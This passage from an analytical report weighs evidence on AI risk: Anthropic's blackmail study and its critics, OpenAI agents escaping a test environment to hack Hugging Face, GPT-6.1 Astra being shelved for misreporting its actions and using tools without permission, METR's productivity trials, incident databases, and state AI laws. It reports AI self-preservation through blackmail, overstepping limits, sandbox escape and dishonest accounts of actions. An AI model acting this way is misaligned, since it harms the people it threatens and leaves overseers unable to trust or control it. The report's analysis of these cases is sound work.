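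They also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the fictional scenario used in the test. Researchers give a model two conflicting goals, the model sometimes follows one and sometimes the other, and the paper reports that it resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better might be just as inconsistent, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

The complaint about missing controls applies less to the blackmail study than to other studies the critics discuss, because Anthropic did run the scenario without the threat to the agent and the goal conflict. The dessert comparison also leaves out the fact that developers train their models not to threaten people, whereas recommending the wrong dessert violates no such training. Even if the agent was only pursuing the goal it had been given, its safety training failed to prevent the blackmail.

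Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model's harmful behavior is much less worrying if it is a form of following instructions, since people can tell a compliant model what to do. Anthropic had tested explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage, and found that they made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

Another Anthropic experiment bears on whether the models were role-playing. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had simply been role-playing in an obvious test, we would expect the opposite. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, as Summerfield and colleagues warn, so the comparison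 weakens the role-play explanation without refuting it.

Part of the disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty. Summerfield and colleagues reject the suggestion that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic, which they think invites groupthink. They are right about belief, because the size of a danger doesn't make it more probable, but deciding how to act is different. A manager could accept all four criticisms, put the chance of such behavior in a real office at 1 percent, and still refuse to let an agent read private email unsupervised, because supervising it takes little effort. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI changes fast enough to justify publishing some rough findings early, though they think the field has gone too far in that direction.

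### What happened outside the scenario

By the summer of 2026, it was harder to argue that agents behaved harmfully only in invented scenarios. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

Nobody scripted this breach, so the objection about 200 prompts doesn't apply to it. But it was not blackmail, and it doesn't show that an agent would threaten somebody to save itself. Whether it is "like" the 2025 study depends on which claim the study was supposed to support. The breach supports the broad claim that capable agents can do serious harm their developer didn't intend, but it offers little support for the narrower claim that they act to preserve themselves.

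### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own researchers had found in alignment tests. It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives the reasons, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

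These faults are much less dramatic than blackmail, but they are easier to connect to ordinary use. For example, a customer who asks an agent to tidy a database needs to know what it deleted. The tests also used the model's predecessor as a baseline, and Jain said the new model was worse in both respects. Summerfield and colleagues found that much research on scheming lacked this kind of comparison.

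OpenAI also had a rule for acting on the result, since it already used an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some training for two weeks and, according to OpenAI's account of the period, raised its alignment thresholds. The breach may therefore have mattered as much as the later tests, because a model with the same scores might have passed a few months earlier. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

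A developer that gives up a release loses money and attention, so the report is hard to dismiss as salesmanship. A determined skeptic could still suspect OpenAI of presenting a commercial disappointment as caution, but Zeff reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help.

The decision is weak evidence that the coalitions learn from each other. OpenAI's president helps fund the campaign for few rules, but the company had accepted that alignment tests could be grounds for holding back a model before it saw this one fail. The episode also does not settle what government should do. An opponent of regulation can point out that a company found a fault and held back its product without being legally required to. A supporter can answer that the public was relying on one company's judgment, and that a competitor with the same scores might have gone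 ahead.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools was unwelcome to people who expected fast progress. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

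The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The raw averages showed a larger slowdown of 34 percent. The 19 percent figure corrects for the tasks with AI being slightly harder by chance, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Its plausible range was wide, from 2 to 39 percent.

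Screen recordings and interviews suggested some reasons for the result. The programmers already knew their projects well, accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to beginners, new projects or later models, but they took it as some evidence that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is in practice.

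The trial gave critics of AI companies something to cite. *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they’re faster*, a Bucknell University blog post, described the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and others as out of touch with reality and expressed a wish that the trial would appear in their news feeds. The programmer lmorchard, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, noticed plenty of people saying "I told you so" but was unconvinced, because the sample was small and specific and the result contradicted a month of personal experience. The objection to the sample is fair, but the one from personal experience is weak, since the participants had also come away feeling faster.

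The result was equally awkward for people who fear that AI will soon automate AI research and for companies that promise abundance if government leaves them alone. It pleased those who think both groups exaggerate. Readers who suspect METR of favoring alarm cannot attribute this finding to that bias.

### What METR has found since

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers 18 percent less time (plausible range 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more), so neither result rules out no effect.

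METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

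Suppose, for example, that AI saves 5 percent of the time on 60 tasks and 50 percent on another 40 equally long tasks. The true average saving is 23 percent. If programmers keep 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only about 11 percent. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It judged that programmers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that the experiment gave only weak evidence of how much faster.

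Some less careful enthusiasts posted that METR had now demonstrated an 18 percent boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected this claim. The posts had used the more favorable of two uncertain numbers, much as critics had treated a result about 16 experts as if it applied to AI coding in general.

METR published the data from both experiments, so outsiders could check them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second set and estimated a saving of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot. This fits METR's worry about the tasks that programmers withheld.

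Surveys give much larger estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered that the programmers in the first trial had been wrong by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also lean toward enthusiasts.

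By October 2026, METR was estimating that AI had substantially accelerated research at Anthropic. Someone who still cites the 2025 slowdown as evidence about current AI is relying on results from tools more than a year out of date.

### Discounting a test and dismissing its source

| | Blackmail study | GPT-6.1 Astra tests | Programmer trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | Anthropic, testing its own and rivals' models | OpenAI, testing its own model | METR, which sells no AI models |
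| Setting | Invented company with few options | OpenAI's internal tests | Real work on real projects |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Yes, with the code Anthropic published | Not while the model is unreleased | They can reanalyze the data, but few programmers will now work without AI |
| Policy implication | Supervise agents, perhaps | Release the model or not | None directly |

The blackmail study's artificial scenario doesn't by itself explain why it persuaded so few opponents. The British hacking tests also used invented companies, and Trump officials took their results seriously. However, those tests demonstrated an ability, while the blackmail study showed a tendency that may depend on the details of the story. Ease of checking doesn't explain the difference either. The GPT-6.1 Astra result was the hardest of the three for outsiders to check, but it was the only one that led directly to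 a decision, because the people who believed it also had the authority to act on it.

A reasonable objection identifies something about the test that researchers could change. The complaint about 200 prompts does this, because researchers could write 100 office scenarios before running any of them, test each on current models, and publish every result. Someone who objected only to the selection of prompts would then have to accept the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* also recommends changes that researchers could make, such as stating a hypothesis in advance and inviting opponents to collaborate.

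No experiment could answer Sacks's best-known attack on Anthropic, because an alarming result would look like more of the strategy he alleges. On October 14, 2025, replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The charge is a reason to check Anthropic's claims with extra care, but it cannot explain what other people find when they run Anthropic's code themselves.

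A reasonable objection can take researchers' motives into account. Summerfield and colleagues observe that most papers on scheming come from a small, close-knit group who expect superhuman AI soon, and that sincere concern can lead researchers to read too much into what they see. They argue for stronger safeguards against bias on these grounds, but they still examine the papers one by one.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were not faking their fears. If that is right, the accusation of deceit is wrong, but the quality of the study is unchanged. The same article quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator worried about AI, who also thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere but calls the company hypocritical for building the technology. Worried readers who reject a reassuring safety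 report only because they consider the company hypocritical are making the same mistake as Sacks.

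## Incident records and reported harms

Critics of the blackmail study asked for unscripted cases from actual use. Such cases exist, and a legislator can't dismiss harm to a real person as contrived. But it is much harder to tell from the records how often a harm occurs, which the two sides usually argue about next.

### How events enter the databases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive built from press reports and public submissions. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to answer: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped cause the event, whether anyone suffered harm or nearly did, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record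 allegations without ruling on them.

The guide normally excludes forecasts, failures confined to testing, and security demonstrations that harm nobody. It would therefore exclude the blackmail study but probably include the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated collection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the collection draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort events involving AI into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. They then check the individual articles and merge duplicate events.

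The category of hazards is very broad. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included both a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center components. It also listed the deletion of a law professor's lecture notes as an incident, though the professor later recovered them.

The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards at that point, up from about 17,048 in the OECD's mid-September total. The increase averages roughly 34 a day, more than twice the rate of 435 a month that Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives for the start of 2026. Some of the difference may come from older events added later, or from counting hazards along with incidents.

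The AI Incident Database is much smaller. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that it recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's editors keep revising the totals for past years. The editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

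At least 15 of those entries concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there, then searched the local press and worked backward. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence, so anyone who treated the roundup as a survey would badly misjudge where such manipulation happens.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

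reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

The count for 2025 was 55 percent higher than for 2024. If people used AI twice as much and the share reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22 percent. If the share reported also halved, harm per use rose by 55 percent. The count alone is not enough to tell whether harm per use rose or fell. For airlines, by contrast, fatalities can be compared with passenger miles, according to the AI Incident Database's page on its criteria.

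The share of harms reported also varies by type. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognize AI's part in it and report it, and the database must pick up the report. If dramatic harms have a 90 percent chance of passing each filter, about 66 percent will enter the database. If quiet harms have a 50 percent chance at each, about 6 percent will. If both types were equally common, the database would then contain about ten times as many dramatic harms as quiet ones.

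*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving car collisions in California with incidents in the AI Incident Database. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles driven each year. The correlation between monthly collisions and database incidents was only 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they move together perfectly. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation to just 0.199. Incidents per mile appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but that decline could easily be chance.

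Incident rates are unusually easy to calculate for self-driving cars, since nobody keeps a public record of chatbot conversations comparable to miles driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to measure incidents relative to use, but acknowledges that public attention raises the number of reported incidents and familiarity lowers it. It describes underreporting as probably the larger problem.

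Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links 1,901 incidents to the companies involved. OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, which could reflect worse products, more users or closer press coverage. Each camp can also cite the trend that suits it, because the OECD's incident total is rising while incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because news coverage doesn't measure how much AI is used.

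### Sexual deepfakes

Lawmakers have agreed most widely about fake sexual images of real people. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2, with two Republicans opposed. Its main Senate sponsors were the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz had taken up the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate circulated fake nude pictures of her.

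The vote is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, and no AI policy camp had defended sharing fake ones without consent. Legislators learned from the cases about a gap in the law that most of them were already willing to close.

The law also required little compromise from people who oppose regulating AI developers. It punishes those who publish the images and imposes duties on platforms, but it doesn't restrict who may build an image generator. Within weeks of its signing, Cruz was leading the effort to stop states from regulating AI, which didn't contradict his support for the law.

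Opposition came mainly from digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They accepted that the images do harm but feared that the 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material. A record of how many removal requests turned out to be false would address that objection, but more reports of victims would not.

Some evidence supports acting through platforms. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents fell below the level their model predicted after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020. They found no such benefit from broad frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act. But incidents were rare in 2020, and the tools have since spread to anonymous users whom no regulator can order to stop. Atherton's roundup includes two criminal cases under the Take It Down Act. These show that prosecutors are using the law, but they don't show that it deters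 anyone.

The European Union went further by banning "nudification" apps themselves from December 2, 2026. Its AI Act of 2024 had not listed them among prohibited practices, so European lawmakers did change their position on a ban. Pressure for one grew after users of X got Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs around the start of 2026.

Even this change did not require lawmakers to rethink regulation in general. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment containing the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A lawmaker who wanted lighter rules could therefore support the whole package.

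### Chatbots and minors

Harm to children from chatbots did more to create new alliances. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. Parents from both families testified the next month before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Republican Josh Hawley. Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal then introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

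In October 2025 California enacted SB 243, which requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and adds protections for minors. It passed the state senate by 33 to 3 and the assembly by 59 to 1. Democrats held 30 of the 40 senate seats, so at least three Republicans voted for it. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he feared it would keep minors from using these products at all.

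Most of the leading legislators were already persuaded. Hawley, Blumenthal and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn had spent years accusing social media companies of harming children, and they extended that view to chatbots. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern in state legislatures, where the response to an AI problem depends on the policy area it becomes part of. Child safety already had experienced advocates in both parties, and they became allies of people who wanted AI regulated for other reasons.

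The companies changed their practices. Character.AI, for example, stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. But it was facing lawsuits and possible legislation, so the decision doesn't show whether its executives had come to think the product was dangerous.

A lawsuit also leaves room for factual disagreement. A skeptic can accept that a teenager confided in a chatbot before a suicide and still doubt that the chatbot caused it. So many teenagers use chatbots that some of these users would have died by suicide anyway. To show that chatbots raise the risk, researchers would need to compare similar teenagers who use them more and less.

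The incident record could also understate the harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children, none of which includes a child's own account. It warns that such records overrepresent sudden, legally visible events. Growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely leads to a news story or court record.

Legislators responded to sexual images and to chatbots linked to self-harm, violence and similar dangers, although Atherton's roundup has fewer entries on these harms (12 and 11) than on scams and impersonation (27). Young victims, a company to hold responsible and an existing coalition probably mattered more than the number of recorded cases.

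### The fight over state laws

These harms had their clearest political effect on preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In mid-2025, Cruz and others tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with an exception for child-safety laws, then rejected it because she thought the exception was too weak. She proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1.

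Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it had clearly failed, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted against removing it. Blackburn wanted Congress to protect children before it stopped states from doing so, but she did not reject preemption in principle.

Supporters of preemption tried again with an executive order in December 2025. It created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would not preempt state child-safety protections.

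The White House framework of March 2026 continued this approach, and the people negotiating over it were unusually open about their reasons. Mitchell reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed group Build American AI, considered child protections the only way to win the child-safety coalition's support for preemption. Leamer called the protections good policy but also "smart politics". Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative family group, said his side needed to make deals too. These statements are better evidence that the two sides were bargaining than that either had changed its mind. Leamer may always have favored protecting children, but he did not claim that incidents had changed his view of state regulation.

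The harms still gave advocates bargaining power. A few days after the White House released the framework, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable for harming young people's mental health. Janet Vestal Kelly, who leads the child-safety group Alliance for a Better Future, told Mitchell that technology companies had more lobbyists, "but we have leverage".

In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. An AI safety group also objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year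 preemption of state laws* (2026).

The same two members also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill by November. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. On November 19 Trahan proposed also preserving any state law more protective than the federal one. As of late November Congress had not passed a preemption law, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January.

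Reports of harm to children have therefore mostly helped protect laws about children. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state rules in the three areas that matter most to people worried about catastrophe. Those areas are also the most likely to produce better evidence, since mandatory incident reports could include details that press reports omit.

People have had less legal protection from discrimination by automated systems, which is harder to detect and attribute. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 law on the subject with a weaker one that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements. Low visibility probably isn't the only reason for the weaker protection, because xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law.

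### What the lack of a catastrophe shows

People who expect AI to change the world gradually find several years of heavy use without a catastrophe reassuring. People worried about advanced AI reply that this record is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

The gaps in incident databases hardly affect this argument, because nobody would miss a catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues warn that having no recorded cases of a harm is "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence", and this is right for harms that are easy to miss. For catastrophes, the strength of a clean record as evidence depends on how probable that record would have been if AI were dangerous.

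Suppose that at the end of 2022 someone gave a 20 percent probability to a theory that AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that, if the theory is true, there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year from 2023. The probability of four clean years is then

0.9^4 ≈ 0.66

compared with about 1 if the theory is false. By Bayes' rule, the person's confidence in the theory should fall to about 14 percent. But if the theory says that the danger begins only with the systems of 2028, a clean record through 2026 was certain either way and should change nothing.

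| Theory of the danger | Confidence at end of 2022 | After a clean record through 2026 | After a clean record through 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance a year from 2023 | 20% | 14% | 5% |
| 10% chance a year from 2028 | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The record so far is therefore evidence against predictions of disaster from models like those of 2023. It is very weak evidence against the views of the concerned group in the 2023 forecasting project, whose median date for AI overtaking humanity was 2045. Skeptics also cannot treat all the years since 2022 as repeated trials of one technology, since Atherton and McGregor caution researchers that a system can change substantially while keeping the same name.

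People worried about AI could abuse this reasoning by moving the start of the danger later after each safe year, so that their theory never loses support. They can avoid this by saying in advance which capabilities would begin the dangerous period, and by lowering their estimates of the risk if AI has those capabilities for years without a disaster.

In addition to the Hugging Face breach, the OECD's monitor lists a June 2026 breach of an Australian health department website by an OpenAI agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced a new AI safety regulator, although his government had decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. This change of position followed an incident more clearly than any in the American fight over state laws, but it doesn't show that opponents of regulation in Australia agreed with it.

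Suppose breaches like these were three times as likely by now if later systems will be dangerous than if they won't be. The breaches would then raise a 20 percent estimate of that danger to about 43 percent, even with no catastrophe. A skeptic could reasonably dispute the factor of three, since limited damage is also likely if people can catch and correct AI's failures. The two sides would then disagree about what a contained failure means, as supporters and opponents of nuclear power did when they read about the same breakdown.
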